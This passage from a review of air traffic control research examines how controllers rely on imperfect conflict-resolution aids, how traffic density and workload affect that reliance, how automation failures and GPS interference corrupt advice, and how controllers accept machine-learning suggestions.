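It can be sensible to keep using an aid even after trusting it less. If the aid is right 80% of the time and a hurried person working alone is right 70% of the time, accepting every suggestion is better than working alone. Accepting only the correct suggestions would be better still. A steady overall rate of dependence does not show whether the participants did this, because someone who accepts 80% of suggestions at random has the same rate as someone who accepts only the 80% that are correct.

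People sometimes misjudge how often to follow imperfect advice. Woroch, Zingale and Masalonis (2017), in *Traffic Flow Management Tools*, cite a laboratory study in which some participants learned that an aid was about 80% reliable and then agreed with it about 80% of the time. If the judgement is yes or no and they choose at random when to disagree, they will be right in 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of cases, compared with 80% if they always agree.

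In an experiment by the same group published in 2015, which Woroch and colleagues summarise, the "unreliable" aid still resolved the conflict without creating a new one 80% of the time. Participants did best with the reliable aid and worst with none. *Integration of conflict resolution automation and vertical situation display*, a later study by the group (Trapsilawati, Chen and colleagues, 2021), found that advisories improved resolution performance by 13.7% and cut workload by 46.4% compared with manual work.

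The effect on workload was much larger than the effect on performance. Controllers may be very glad of an aid that halves their effort but improves their performance only slightly, but its safety value depends on what they do with the time it frees. The possible gain in performance also depends on how well people do in the simulator without the aid. An aid that is right 80% of the time can help people who often fail without it, but controllers in real sectors very seldom lose separation, so the same aid would not necessarily make their traffic safer.

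### How much 12 people at each density can show

Trapsilawati and colleagues concluded in 2016 that advisories would help across traffic densities. Their results support a benefit at each of the two densities tested, but are much weaker evidence that the benefit is the same size at both.

To compare the benefits, one takes the improvement with the aid in each group and subtracts one from the other:

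*I* = (*A*ₕ − *M*ₕ) − (*A*ₘ − *M*ₘ)

*A* is the average score with the aid, *M* is the average manual score, and the subscripts stand for high and medium density. *I* is the statistical interaction, and if it is zero, density does not change the aid's benefit.

Suppose individual improvements have a standard deviation *s*. With 12 different people in each group, the standard error of *I* is *s*√(1/12 + 1/12), or 0.41*s*, and the 95% interval extends about 0.85*s* either side of the measured value. If the aid improved both groups by an average of 10 points and *s* were also 10, the measured interaction would be zero, but the true benefit could be as much as 8.5 points larger or smaller in dense traffic than in medium traffic.

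Under the same assumptions, if the true interaction were half of *s*, an experiment of this size would detect it only about one time in five. Raising that to four times in five would take about 64 people at each density. Researchers usually reduce the number needed by having each person work at both densities. This removes most of the differences between people from the comparison, but it lengthens the experiment and gives each person more practice.

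Comparing only two densities also can't show whether the benefit rises as traffic builds and then falls once participants are too busy to catch faulty advice. *Transparency and Conflict Resolution Automation Reliability in Air Traffic Control* (Trapsilawati, Wickens and colleagues, 2017) again reports benefits across traffic loads, for both novices and professionals. This makes it less likely that the benefit disappears in busier traffic of the kind simulated, but it does not show at what density an imperfect aid would begin to do harm.

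### Automating routine tasks

Software can also help a busy controller by taking over other work. Researchers at NASA's Ames Research Center ran a series of part-task studies, which simulate one part of a job, to find out which tasks to automate. In the first study, in March 2015, eight retired controllers watched a simulated high-altitude sector near Cleveland. They marked pairs of aircraft they expected to lose separation, but they did not resolve the conflicts.

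In half the runs, software handled the check-ins and handoffs, the exchanges by which one sector passes an aircraft to the next. In the other half, the controllers did this themselves. They always had to find the conflicts without help. Claudatos reanalysed the data from the 60-minute runs:

| Traffic | Average aircraft | Routine tasks | Workload (1 to 6) | Conflicts missed | Average warning before loss of separation |
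|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current level | 11.5 | Manual | 3.03 | 5% | 247 seconds |
| Current level | 11.5 | Automated | 2.81 | 3% | 259 seconds |
| 20% higher | 15.1 | Manual | 3.57 | 11% | 304 seconds |
| 20% higher | 15.1 | Automated | 3.21 | 4% | 286 seconds |

Workload rose significantly with traffic (effect size 1.15 standard deviations). Automation reduced workload, but the reduction just missed significance (*p* = 0.07). Even with the routine tasks automated, the controllers rated the denser traffic as harder work than current traffic handled entirely by hand.

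The most striking result is the fall in missed conflicts from 11% to 4%, but that is only about ten misses against four across all eight controllers, and Claudatos does not report a significance test. The fall is consistent with the idea that routine work displaces scanning in dense traffic, but a larger study could easily change the size of the difference.

Contrary to what Claudatos expected, warning times were longer in denser traffic, even though controllers missed more conflicts there and each miss counted as a warning of zero seconds. Claudatos suggests that controllers with time to spare kept watching a doubtful pair until they would normally have acted. If so, marking a conflict later does not always mean worse detection, and warning time is a poor measure of how much an aid helps. Claudatos reports in the abstract that detection was slowest in light traffic with automation, but the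 results show it was slowest in light traffic without automation.

Claudatos describes an older simulation with traffic increases much larger than 20%. Prevot, Homola and Mercer (2008) tested retired controllers and students at current, double and triple traffic levels. Software detected all the conflicts, and in some runs it also proposed resolutions, which the participants could change. At triple the current traffic, the participants could cope only when the software proposed resolutions. In current traffic, the students used the proposals about half the time, while the retired controllers used them nearly every time. However, when the retired controllers had time to work out their own resolutions, these caused less delay than the software's.

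### Taking conflict detection away from the controller

NASA's second study, in May 2015, also used eight retired controllers and a single sector. The aircraft count peaked at 18 in the runs at current traffic levels and at 22 in the denser runs. The controllers now had to resolve the conflicts, and the researchers wanted to know whether finding a conflict helps a controller resolve it.

In one condition the controllers detected and resolved conflicts much as they do now. In the other, the radar display hid all the traffic until a conventional conflict probe predicted a conflict. The aircraft then appeared, with the conflicting pair highlighted. Mercer, Gomez and colleagues (2016), in *Impact of Automation Support on the Conflict Resolution Task*, measured how often the controllers issued a resolution within 30 seconds of detection:

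| Conflicts counted | Probe detected them | Controller detected them |
|---|---|---|
| All | 49% | 59% |
| Current traffic | 46% | 56% |
| 20% higher traffic | 51% | 64% |
| Both aircraft level | 52% | 61% |
| At least one climbing or descending | 36% | 43% |

The researchers concluded that being involved in detecting conflicts helps controllers resolve them faster, perhaps most in dense traffic. The average response times did not support this. They were slightly shorter when the probe detected the conflicts, but the differences were not significant.

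The figures above combine 20-minute and 60-minute runs, and the original finding does not hold in the 60-minute runs alone. *How Important is Conflict Detection to the Conflict Resolution Task?* (Mercer, Gabets and colleagues, 2017) reports that the gap in quick resolutions shrank to 51% against 53% in these longer runs. The average response took 45 seconds with the probe and 68 seconds without it, a difference that favoured the probe but was also not statistically significant (*p* = 0.088).

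The response-time measure has its own problems. When controllers detected conflicts themselves, timing started when they pressed a key to mark the conflict, so a controller who worked out the solution before pressing it would seem very quick. Screen recordings also showed that controllers who had been following the traffic sometimes deliberately waited so that a clearance would fit into a larger plan. With the display hidden, they tended to fix a conflict as soon as they saw it, so a fast response can reflect a cruder solution.

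In the longer runs, workload on the six-point scale was lower when the probe detected conflicts (1.7 in current traffic and 2.1 in denser traffic) than when the controllers did (2.5 and 3.1). The controllers answered questions about the traffic with similar accuracy in both conditions, but took a second longer when they had not been watching for conflicts. Mercer and colleagues think this delay may matter little in practice. The probe was not scripted to fail, so the study does not show how a controller with a blank display would cope with a conflict that the probe missed.

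### Reliability and workload in flow management

Flow managers reroute flights around storms and congestion, usually before departure. Their mistakes cause delays more often than danger, but like controllers, they have to judge a tool's advice while doing other work. Woroch and colleagues built a simplified version of this job for 16 volunteers at an FAA research centre, none of whom had experience with flow management tools.

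In each scenario, a storm had closed the usual routes of five flights. The participant had four minutes to choose new routes, with six options for each flight. Each route earned a score based on weather, congestion in two areas and delay, up to a nominal 1,000 points. Participants could inspect any route, but its details took three seconds to appear. Checking all five routes that a tool had not recommended for each flight would take 75 seconds of waiting, almost a third of the available time.

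The researchers varied three things in every participant's scenarios:

- **Reliability.** With a single recommendation, the reliable tool suggested the best route for four flights and the second-best for the fifth. The unreliable tool suggested the second-best route twice and the third-best three times.
- **Number of recommendations.** The tool offered one route or three. Two further scenarios had no tool.
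- **Workload.** Participants also had to report congested sectors and sort messages. They had four of each task in the easier scenarios and ten of each in the harder ones.

Scores were lower when workload was high and when the tool was unreliable. Unreliable advice also lowered scores more when workload was high (interaction *F*(1, 14) = 7.24, *p* = 0.018). Partial eta squared, the share of otherwise unexplained variation that an effect accounts for, was 0.34 for the interaction, 0.76 for reliability and 0.79 for workload.

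Those effects were consistent and are large by the usual standards, but the differences in score were small. Average scores in every condition stayed between about 3,950 and 4,300 out of a nominal 5,000 points. The unreliable tool's suggestions were never dangerous, since every open route was safe to fly. The experiment shows that people under pressure become less able to improve on mediocre advice, but it did not test whether they would catch advice that put two aircraft on converging paths.

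Half the participants learned in advance which of the tool's two algorithms worked well for eastbound flights and which for westbound. This information made no difference when participants had time to compare routes, but the informed group scored higher when they were busy (*p* = 0.010). They also matched their reliance more closely to the tool's reliability. They rated its performance at 7.2 out of 10 in the reliable scenarios and 4.0 in the unreliable ones, while the uninformed group rated it at 5.5 and 4.8. But flight direction is an unusually simple cue, and a controller would find it much harder to apply a rule that depended on density, climbs and the weather at once.

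The participants' own accounts of their reliance should be interpreted cautiously because they were inconsistent. After the experiment, participants rated their likelihood of following the tool at 6.6 when busy and 4.8 when not. But their ratings after each flight barely changed with workload, averaging 5.16 in the busy scenarios and 5.14 in the others. This 0.02-point difference is statistically significant but too small to matter.

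Woroch and colleagues also recommend that a reliable tool offer one suggestion and a less reliable tool offer several. Participants did better with one suggestion when the tool was reliable, which supports the first recommendation. With the unreliable tool, however, the difference between one suggestion and three was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.264), so the results do not support offering several.

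### Experiments that share people or data

There are fewer independent experiments than publications. Both papers by Mercer and colleagues analyse NASA's second study, and the later one uses part of the earlier one's data. Claudatos used data from the first study. The same eight retired controllers probably took part in both NASA studies, because each study's eight participants averaged 24.9 years of experience and the studies took place two months apart in the same laboratory.

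In a follow-up to the flow-management research, Woroch and Zingale (2019, *Traffic Flow Management (TFM) Tools*) trained eight new volunteers with slides alone. They compared these volunteers with existing data from the 2017 experiment, whose participants had also practised during the training. The practice helped in the first trial scenario but not in the main task.

*Effects of automation reliability in different traffic density environment* (Thian and Chen, 2015), a student project at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, found that the reliability of a conflict resolution aid affected the percentage of conflicts that participants resolved. The project may overlap with the Trapsilawati studies, several of which originated at the same university. Chen was also one of Trapsilawati's co-authors, and the project combined the same two factors as the 2016 experiment. Counting it as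 a separate confirmation would be unsafe without knowing whether the participants were the same.

### Why the results differ

Some of these experiments found that imperfect aids help, and others found that they do harm. A simple model shows how both can be true. Let *a* be the share of suggestions that are correct, *c* the chance that the person catches and repairs a faulty one, and *m* the person's success rate without the aid. If the person always follows correct advice, the gain from the aid is:

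*a* + (1 − *a*)*c* − *m*

Here are three invented cases in which the aid is always 80% reliable:

| Situation | Success without the aid | Chance of catching a faulty suggestion | Success with the aid | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet traffic, skilled controller | 95% | 90% | 98% | +3 points |
| Dense traffic, novice | 70% | 30% | 86% | +16 points |
| Dense traffic, skilled controller | 90% | 20% | 84% | −6 points |

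Heavier traffic lowers both unaided performance (*m*) and the ability to catch the aid's errors (*c*). The aid becomes more valuable if *m* falls faster and less valuable if *c* does. It stops helping when its reliability falls to (*m* − *c*)/(1 − *c*), which is 57% for the novice in the table and 87.5% for the skilled controller in dense traffic. Woroch and colleagues cite a finding that imperfect alerts are useful to busy people if the alerts are at least 70% to 75% accurate, but under this model no single figure can be a safe minimum for every controller in every sector.

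Expertise raises *m*, so professionals have less to gain from advice. This may help to explain why *Human Factors Evaluation of Conflict Resolution Advisories in the En Route Domain* (Hah, Willems and colleagues, 2013) reported a different result from Trapsilawati and colleagues. In this FAA simulation with 12 current controllers, conventional advisories changed neither workload nor the time and distance that aircraft flew, although the controllers solved potential conflicts quickly and mostly liked the tool. American controllers already had a conflict probe at the time, so a new aid had less to add. Professionals also have their own preferred solutions, and in a later trial of machine-learning advice, Hilburn, Cocchioni and Bonelli found that personalising the advice affected how readily controllers accepted it.

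Time pressure can increase either the benefit or the harm of imperfect advice. Xu, Wickens and Rantanen (2005), in *Pilots' Conflict Detection with Imperfect Conflict Alerting System*, found that about half their pilots depended on conflict alerts and benefited from them, but only on difficult problems. Wrong alerts did no measurable harm. In the flow-management task, by contrast, unreliable advice did the most harm when participants were busy. The pilots judged conflicts one at a time, while the flow-management participants had to turn away from the routes to answer messages.

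The type of error also affects *c*. A false alarm shows the controller which two aircraft to check, while a missed conflict gives the controller no reason to look. An advisory that creates a secondary conflict is harder to classify, because it seems to have worked until the new conflict develops. Its effect depends on how soon that happens, and a tool that reports only whether the original conflict was resolved would count the advisory as a success. A second-best route never becomes an emergency, so results from the flow-management task may understate the harm from bad separation advice.

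People also need access to the raw data to catch an error. NASA's blank display showed none of it between conflicts, while participants in the flow-management task could buy three seconds of it at a time. Rovira and Parasuraman recommended in 2010 that designers let controllers inspect the data behind a conflict probe. Checking an alert means examining two aircraft, but checking an advisory means comparing the proposed path with every aircraft nearby. If each comparison takes three seconds, checking an advisory takes 15 seconds with five aircraft nearby and a minute with 20. An aircraft at 450 knots flies 7.5 nautical miles in that minute, so the advice may be out of date by the time the controller has checked it.

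## Abnormal conditions: bad data, failed automation and unusual flights

Checking an advisory against the raw data helps only if the data are right. In an abnormal condition, a position on the display may be false, an aircraft may leave the path that the software predicted for it, or the software itself may fail. Each of these makes advice wrong in a different way and gives the controller different clues:

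| What breaks | Examples | How the advice becomes wrong | What the controller could notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | False or missing satellite positions, a radar with the wrong time | The software calculates correctly from false data | Two sources that disagree, or a track that jumps or disappears |
| Assumptions | Storm avoidance, emergencies, an aircraft off its clearance, closed airspace | The positions are right, but the aircraft will not fly the predicted path | A pilot's call or refusal, or a level or heading that does not match the clearance |
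| The tool | A conflict wrongly marked as solved, or a list of conflicts that do not exist | The data are right, but the output is wrong or missing | Often nothing, unless the controller checks the traffic independently |

One event can cause several of these problems. False satellite signals, for example, can corrupt an aircraft's reported position and steer the aircraft off its route. A learned model is also subject to distribution shift, because its training data probably include few such events. None of the experiments below used machine learning, so they show how people cope with faulty advice but not how often a learned model would give it.

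### How common satellite interference has become

Satellite navigation systems such as GPS give an aircraft its position and the time. Jamming overpowers the satellite signals, so the receiver can no longer calculate its position. Spoofing replaces them with counterfeit signals that make the receiver calculate a false position.

Reports of jamming rose by 67% between 2023 and 2025, and reports of spoofing by 193%, according to IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association. These counts depend on how many crews file reports. IATA's data recorded on aircraft, which avoid that problem, also show an increase, with an estimated 59 losses of GPS per 1,000 flights in 2025, up from 31 in 2022, according to The Hitavada's *Rising GPS interference incidents a concern* (2025).

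Regional rates differ widely from the average. Sweden and five neighbouring countries told the International Civil Aviation Organization that Russian interference disrupted nearly 123,000 flights between January and April 2025. In April it affected more than 27% of flights in the region, according to GPS World's *123,000 flights disrupted by GNSS jamming* (2025).

The European Union's aviation safety agency, EASA (2026), ranks blocks of airspace by the share of aircraft that broadcast a poor position-quality code. It listed 43 blocks as the main ones affected in the week to 25 November 2026, including those around Warsaw, Helsinki and Delhi. Its 30-day list omits the Netherlands, although *Dozens of aircraft affected by suspected GPS jamming over The Netherlands* (Noëth, 2026) reported a significant disruption there on 9 November. The agency averages daily figures, so one bad day may have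 little effect on the ranking. Controllers can still encounter interference in regions that are not on the list.

These figures count interference but don't measure its effects on control. CANSO's *Global Navigation Satellite System Interference* (2026) reports those effects for one region next to a conflict zone, where controllers filed 2,653 reports in 2024. In 513 cases, controllers had to give headings to aircraft that could not navigate for themselves. In 50 cases, an aircraft deviated from its clearance, and one of those deviations caused a loss of separation. Some crews report only serious events, so these shares of the reports probably overstate how often interference has consequences.

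EASA and EUROCONTROL's *European Aviation Action Plan for Ensuring Safe Operations during GNSS Interferences* (2026) assumes that interference will persist for the foreseeable future. Interference is already routine in the worst-affected regions.

### How a false position becomes a wrong advisory

Many aircraft use a system called ADS-B to broadcast a position they calculate from satellite signals. Jamming those signals can degrade or remove the position, and spoofing them can make it false.

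Suppose PRE0405 and REK0365 are 15 minutes from the crossing described earlier, on routes that meet at right angles. If nobody acts, PRE0405 will cross first and the two will pass about 3.3 miles apart. But the software receives a position for PRE0405 that is 7.5 miles behind the real one, so it calculates that REK0365 will cross first, with 2.4 miles between them. Slowing PRE0405 by 13 knots would be a sensible remedy for that conflict, as it should widen the gap to 5 miles. Because PRE0405 is actually in front, slowing it reduces the gap to about 0.7 miles.

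If REK0365's reported position were the one 7.5 miles behind, the software would calculate a gap of 8.2 miles and give no alert. In both cases its arithmetic is correct, so it could report high confidence in the result.

If the display shows radar positions, the controller could measure the two distances and find that PRE0405 is closer to the crossing than the advisory implies. If the display uses only the broadcast positions, it will match the advisory. Comparing the aircraft's position with its planned route may not help either, because if the autopilot follows the same false position, the aircraft will drift off its route while its broadcast track stays on it.

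Radar is not always an independent check either. Some radars set their clocks by satellite signals, as do most systems that locate aircraft by timing their transmissions at several ground stations. In August 2024, according to CANSO, spoofing affected three of the five radars serving one control centre. For about five seconds, every aircraft on one sector's display jumped back to an earlier position, and two aircraft at the edge of the airspace disappeared.

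Jumps like that are easy to notice. An aircraft that appeared to move 7.5 miles in 10 seconds would be flying at 2,700 knots, and EASA looks for such impossible speeds as a sign of spoofing. A false position that drifted at 10 knots would look normal but would be 3.3 miles wrong after 20 minutes. The broadcast quality code reveals jamming better than spoofing, because counterfeit signals can look like good ones. CANSO warns that current air traffic systems do not detect spoofing automatically.

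Controllers may get no outside warning of spoofing. The Federal Aviation Administration cannot detect it as it happens and investigates only after someone reports it, according to the Government Accountability Office's *Air Travel Communications Threatened by Spoofing and Jamming Concerns*. In 2022, interference around Dallas confused controllers and delayed more than 230 departures.

### Diagnosing a false position behind the advice

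In 2017, researchers at Delft University of Technology reported an experiment in which a 7.5-mile error like the one above caused the faulty advice. The 16 participants were students and staff who knew the task from earlier studies and courses, but none had worked as a controller. They supervised scripted automation in a sector with about 11 aircraft, all at the same flight level.

The radar positions were always right. In half the measured runs, one aircraft's broadcast position lagged 7.5 nautical miles behind its radar position, an error that field studies had found in real broadcasts. Each run contained four advisories, and in the runs with this error, three of the four were wrong. Participants had 30 seconds to accept or reject each advisory. If they did neither, the automation carried it out.

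All participants could open a solution-space diagram for any aircraft. The diagram is a circle showing the headings and speeds available to that aircraft, with a triangle for each neighbouring aircraft covering those that would cause a conflict with it. The triangles used the broadcast data, so the false position shifted one triangle and left a gap that looked safe but was not. Participants could find the fault by noticing that a triangle did not point at the neighbouring aircraft it represented.

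The researchers compared two versions of this display. One group of eight had only the diagram. The other eight could also click on a triangle to highlight the matching aircraft, or point at an aircraft to highlight its triangle.

The highlighting was meant to help because the mismatch is hard to see at a distance. If the error is at right angles to the line between two aircraft, it shifts the triangle by an angle of:

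Δθ = arctan(*e*/*d*)

Here *e* is the position error and *d* is the distance between the aircraft. An error of 7.5 miles shifts the triangle by 21 degrees at 20 miles but by less than 9 degrees at 50 miles. The researchers judged that nobody would notice the shift by eye beyond about 50 miles.

In the complex traffic, significantly more participants with highlighting than without it identified the faulty aircraft and explained the error (*p* = 0.046). The difference was not significant in the simpler traffic. The complex-traffic result is only suggestive, because each group had eight people and the result is one of many comparisons.

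Better diagnosis did not clearly lead to better decisions. The group with highlighting rejected more of the wrong advice, but the difference was not significant, and both groups often accepted such advice. Because participants could steer an aircraft only after it had received an advisory, many accepted the advice in order to gain control and then gave a different instruction. Others misread the fault as a sideways error, which would have made the advice inefficient but not dangerous. They accepted and adjusted the advice, then had to intervene again when the real conflict developed.

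Participants agreed less with the advice in faulty runs and rated their workload higher. Some evidently sensed that something was wrong but did not work out what it was. In dense traffic, a controller in that position might have to choose between taking time to diagnose the fault and ignoring the tool.

### Storms, emergencies and closed airspace

When pilots fly around a storm, a conflict probe may keep using their old routes, as described earlier. An advisory tool without weather data may also recommend sending aircraft into the storm, because other traffic has left the area and the tool finds no conflicts there. The pilot will probably refuse, which alerts the controller to the problem, but the refusal takes up radio time while the original conflict gets closer.

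An emergency descent breaks the assumption that aircraft stop at their cleared levels. Suppose an aircraft at 37,000 feet loses cabin pressure and descends at 5,000 feet a minute, passing through another 1,000-foot level every 12 seconds. Software that relies on the old clearance will show no conflict with the traffic below, while software that projects the descent may flag nearly every aircraft underneath. The pilot's emergency call is the best clue, but it may come after the descent has begun.

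Spoofing can also cause an aircraft to climb unexpectedly. A cockpit terrain warning system compares the aircraft's position with a map of the ground, so a false position can trigger an urgent instruction to climb. According to CANSO, this happened in June 2024 to an aircraft at 37,000 feet while another was approaching from the opposite direction at 38,000 feet. The first aircraft climbed 400 feet before returning to its level. An alert for aircraft leaving their assigned levels helped controllers notice the climb early, and they warned the crew about the other aircraft.

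No conflict probe could have predicted that climb from the flight plan. The two aircraft already had only the minimum vertical separation, so any climb near the other aircraft would breach it. During an approach, another aircraft climbed at 4,700 feet a minute in response to a false warning, fast enough to gain 1,000 feet in 13 seconds. CANSO considers these climbs the most serious effect of interference on air traffic control. It adds that a false terrain warning can also suppress the cockpit's collision-avoidance advice.

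Closed airspace changes the traffic more slowly. Careen, in *Safe Flight Operations in a more fragmented and conflicted world*, reports that flights over Saudi Arabia rose from 15,395 in August 2025 to 33,073 in August 2026, as conflict closed airspace elsewhere. Flights over Syria rose from 4,709 to 17,293. If the extra flights had the same routes and timing as the old ones, the number of aircraft pairs to check would have risen more than fourfold over Saudi Arabia and more than thirteenfold over Syria. A model trained on the 2025 traffic would have had few examples of the new density, and perhaps none of the new routes.

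Closures for space launches are easier to plan for. In the United States they last just over two hours on average, and someone can enter the closed area into the software beforehand. Until the area is entered, an advisory could resolve a conflict correctly but send an aircraft into it. A controller who knows about the closure can easily spot this error, but may have no visible sign of a false position or an unreported detour.

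### Degree of automation and a single failure

If a tool fails, the controller's chance of noticing depends partly on how much of the work the tool was doing. Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, divide a task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, recommending a decision and carrying it out. The degree of automation is higher when software takes more responsibility and acts at later stages. Highlighting a possible conflict is therefore a lower degree of automation than resolving it.

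Griffiths and colleagues cite a meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues, which found that a higher degree of automation improved routine performance and reduced workload, but weakened situation awareness and made people worse at taking over after a failure. Researchers call this trade-off the lumberjack effect, after the idea that taller trees fall harder.

In another study from 2025, researchers at the University of Western Australia tested whether the two degrees could support each other. They gave 192 participants a simulated air traffic task with a highlighter, a resolver or both. The highlighter marked conflicts and near misses and left the participant to act, while the resolver solved conflicts by itself. The automation failed only once for each participant:

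| Automation provided | What failed | Share who missed the failure, compared with the resolver alone |
|---|---|---|
| Resolver | Resolver | (comparison group) |
| Highlighter and resolver | Resolver only | 8 percentage points lower |
| Highlighter and resolver | Both | 15 percentage points higher |
| Highlighter | Highlighter | 42 percentage points higher |

Participants whose highlighter still worked also detected the resolver's failure 23.6 seconds sooner than those who had only the resolver. An aircraft at 450 knots flies almost 3 nautical miles in that time.

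The 42-point difference is the most striking result because the lumberjack effect would predict fewer missed failures with the highlighter, which had the lower degree of automation. The researchers suggest that participants relied too much on the highlighting to direct their attention. If so, they may have taken the absence of a highlight as a sign that a pair was safe. The lower degree of automation kept them busy resolving conflicts, but they didn't necessarily keep looking for new ones.

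The benefit of having both tools depends on their failing separately. A highlighter and a resolver that use the same false position would probably fail together, and participants did worse when both failed than with the resolver alone. A second tool therefore offers little protection against satellite interference unless it uses a different source of data.

### Taking over from automation that fails repeatedly

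Griffiths and colleagues studied repeated failures with 204 students. Half used a resolver that gave one aircraft in each conflict a new level. The other half used a highlighter that marked every pair at the same level on converging paths, including pairs that would pass safely. The sector usually held about eight aircraft.

Each student worked three 30-minute scenarios with 10 conflicts each. The automation missed two conflicts per scenario, and the student had to find and resolve them. Students with the resolver took 12.1 seconds longer to do so, a moderate difference (0.46 standard deviations). They did not resolve significantly fewer of the missed conflicts (*p* = 0.14).

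This fits the lumberjack effect better than the single-failure experiment does, at least for response times. The frequency of failures may explain why the highlighter did so much better here. After one or two missed conflicts, students had reason to check pairs without highlights, whereas participants in the other study had seen no earlier failure.

The students also rated their workload, fatigue and trust from 1 to 10 every three minutes. A one-point rise in workload above a student's own average cut the odds of resolving the next missed conflict by a factor of 1.75. A student who would otherwise resolve 80% of them would then resolve about 70%. A one-point rise in fatigue would instead lower the 80% to about 74%, and a one-point rise in trust would raise it to about 84%.

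Griffiths and colleagues suggest that students trusted the automation more as they learned to predict its errors, in which case higher trust reflected better calibration. The trust result therefore does not mean that designers should simply encourage trust. The experiment also did not reproduce the group's earlier finding that higher trust slowed people down, or its earlier result on fatigue. The workload result came from natural variation, not from deliberately added traffic, so the experiment does not show how density affects recovery from a failure.

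### Malfunctions in constantly dense traffic

*Mapping the Human Performance Envelope Through Multivariate Information Transfer* (Borghini, Latrach and colleagues, 2026) analysed a simulation with 20 professional controllers, 17 of whom provided usable data. The ethics approval dates from 2017, so the simulated tools may be much older than the analysis.

The sector held more than 15 aircraft throughout, with up to three conflicts at once. The controllers worked through three eight-minute phases, always in the same order:

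1. **High automation.** A conflict solver made small speed changes and marked the aircraft it was handling. Other tools listed coming conflicts, highlighted aircraft that were calling and allowed text messages to 60% of the traffic.
2. **Low automation.** The extra tools disappeared, leaving roughly what controllers use today.
3. **High automation with malfunctions.** The tools returned, but the solver marked some conflicts as handled without solving them, and the conflict probe listed conflicts that made no sense.

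Performance did not differ significantly between the phases on the controllers' own ratings (*p* = 0.52), an expert's ratings (*p* = 0.10) or a combined index (*p* = 0.15). Only 16% of the controllers' worst moments occurred during the malfunctions, compared with 42% in each of the other phases.

Those figures do not show that the malfunctions were harmless. The index was:

performance = (expert's rating ÷ controller's own rating) × (1 ÷ response time)

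Response time measured how long the controller took to answer a pop-up question about their own performance. If a controller halved their own rating and nothing else changed, their score would double. The expert gave only one rating per phase, so the worst minute within a phase depended entirely on the controller's self-rating and how quickly they answered. The analysis does not report losses of separation or how many controllers noticed an unsolved conflict.

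The fixed order also makes the comparison harder. By the time the malfunctions began, the controllers had practised in the scenario for 16 minutes and might have been getting tired. Practice could have hidden the harm from the malfunctions, and fatigue could have exaggerated it. Separating these effects would require a group whose automation worked properly in the last phase, or a different order of phases for different controllers.

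Because of the order of the phases, the simulation also cannot show what happens when automation fails after working well for a long time. The controllers had just spent eight minutes without the extra tools, so they probably had a good picture of the traffic when the faulty tools appeared. Because traffic was dense in every phase, the simulation cannot show whether the malfunctions would have mattered less in a quiet sector.

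### From students and scripted failures to rare events

Students probably miss more conflicts than professionals would, because professionals are better at finding them without help. The students' miss rates are therefore a poor estimate of those in an operations room. But qualified controllers also did worse when a conflict aid failed in the experiments by Metzger and Parasuraman and by Rovira and Parasuraman.

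The frequency of failures has the opposite effect. Griffiths and colleagues' students faced one every 15 minutes, and the Delft participants knew that position errors would occur. A controller whose tool has worked for months has much less reason to expect a failure. Unlike most scripted failures, real abnormal conditions also bring extra work, such as pilots asking for headings, just when the controller needs time to check the advice.

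It is therefore unclear whether these experiments make recovery look easier or harder than it would be for professionals. Comparisons between designs, especially the benefit of a second tool that still works, are more likely to apply to professionals than the measured rates are. The exact number of seconds saved probably won't apply. Griffiths and colleagues call for tests with experts in realistic simulators.

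Such tests are difficult because a first failure can surprise each controller only once, so a study of 20 professionals would provide only 20 observations. If four of them missed the failure, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 8% to 42%.

### Abnormal conditions without controlled evidence

Apart from outright tool failures, these experiments tested only one abnormal condition, a single aircraft whose broadcast position lagged behind an accurate radar position. They did not test spoofing that affects many aircraft, or a timing fault that also corrupts the radar. CANSO's cases show that such events occur, but not what an advisory tool would have suggested or whether a controller would have followed the advice.

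The evidence on unusual flights has a similar gap. None of the experiments introduced an emergency descent, a climb after a false terrain warning, or aircraft avoiding a storm while the tool kept using their old routes. The flow-management task described earlier included a storm, but the researchers scripted the tool's errors separately. None of the experiments compared advice before and after a sudden closure of neighbouring airspace.

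The most serious gap is probably sector-wide interference, which is already common in some regions. It could corrupt the advice for several aircraft and leave the controller with few reliable positions for checking that advice.

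## Trials of machine-learning advice with working controllers

Most of the experiments above used conventional or scripted aids, and many tested whether people catch bad advice. The few trials of learned advice with qualified controllers have mostly studied what makes a controller accept a suggestion. Researchers have concentrated on two possible factors, strategic conformance and transparency. Strategic conformance is the degree to which a tool appears to solve conflicts as the controller would. If a controller usually turns the second aircraft to pass behind the first, an advisory to turn REK0365 behind PRE0405 is conformal, but an advisory to slow REK0365 is not, although it may work just as well. Transparency means showing the controller what the tool predicts and why it suggests a particular manoeuvre.

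### Recorded human solutions presented as automation

In the early 2010s nobody could build a program that was sure to solve a conflict exactly as a particular controller would, so a European project called MUFASA used recorded solutions instead. *Strategic Conformance* (Westin, 2017) describes how 16 controllers at Shannon in Ireland first resolved a series of simulated conflicts by hand. About three weeks later they returned to try what they believed was an automated advisory tool, though it involved no machine learning. Half of its suggestions were replays of the controller's own earlier solution to the same conflict, and half were a colleague's different but workable solution. The researchers had rotated the map and renamed the waypoints, and the controllers reported afterwards that they had not recognised their own work.

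Each run had one planned conflict between two aircraft, with all the traffic at a single level and no wind. Controllers had 15 seconds to accept or reject the advice. The busier scenarios had 8 to 14 aircraft in a square 50 nautical miles wide, and the quieter ones had 3 to 8. Because the researchers created this difference by changing the number of aircraft, it is closer to a difference in traffic density, although Westin calls it a difference in complexity. There were no abnormal events and no wrong advice. The researchers told the controllers that every advisory would solve its conflict, though perhaps not in the best way.

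| | Advice accepted | Average response time |
|---|---|---|
| Controller's own solution | 75.0% | 4.9 seconds |
| Colleague's solution | 56.6% | 5.9 seconds |
| Busier traffic | 74.6% | 5.1 seconds |
| Quieter traffic | 57.0% | 5.7 seconds |

Conformance (*p* = 0.005) and traffic (*p* = 0.004) both significantly affected acceptance. Controllers also agreed more with their own solutions and with advice given in busy traffic. Response time differed significantly with conformance, but its difference with traffic was just short of significance (*p* = 0.059).

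Busy traffic therefore raised acceptance almost as much as familiarity did. Westin attributes this to controllers not fully evaluating the advice under time pressure. The agreement ratings fit this explanation, since the gap between ratings of controllers' own solutions and ratings of a colleague's was about half as large in busy traffic, but that interaction was not significant either (*p* = 0.095). The busy and quiet scenarios also contained different conflicts, so some of the difference may come from the geometry of the conflicts.

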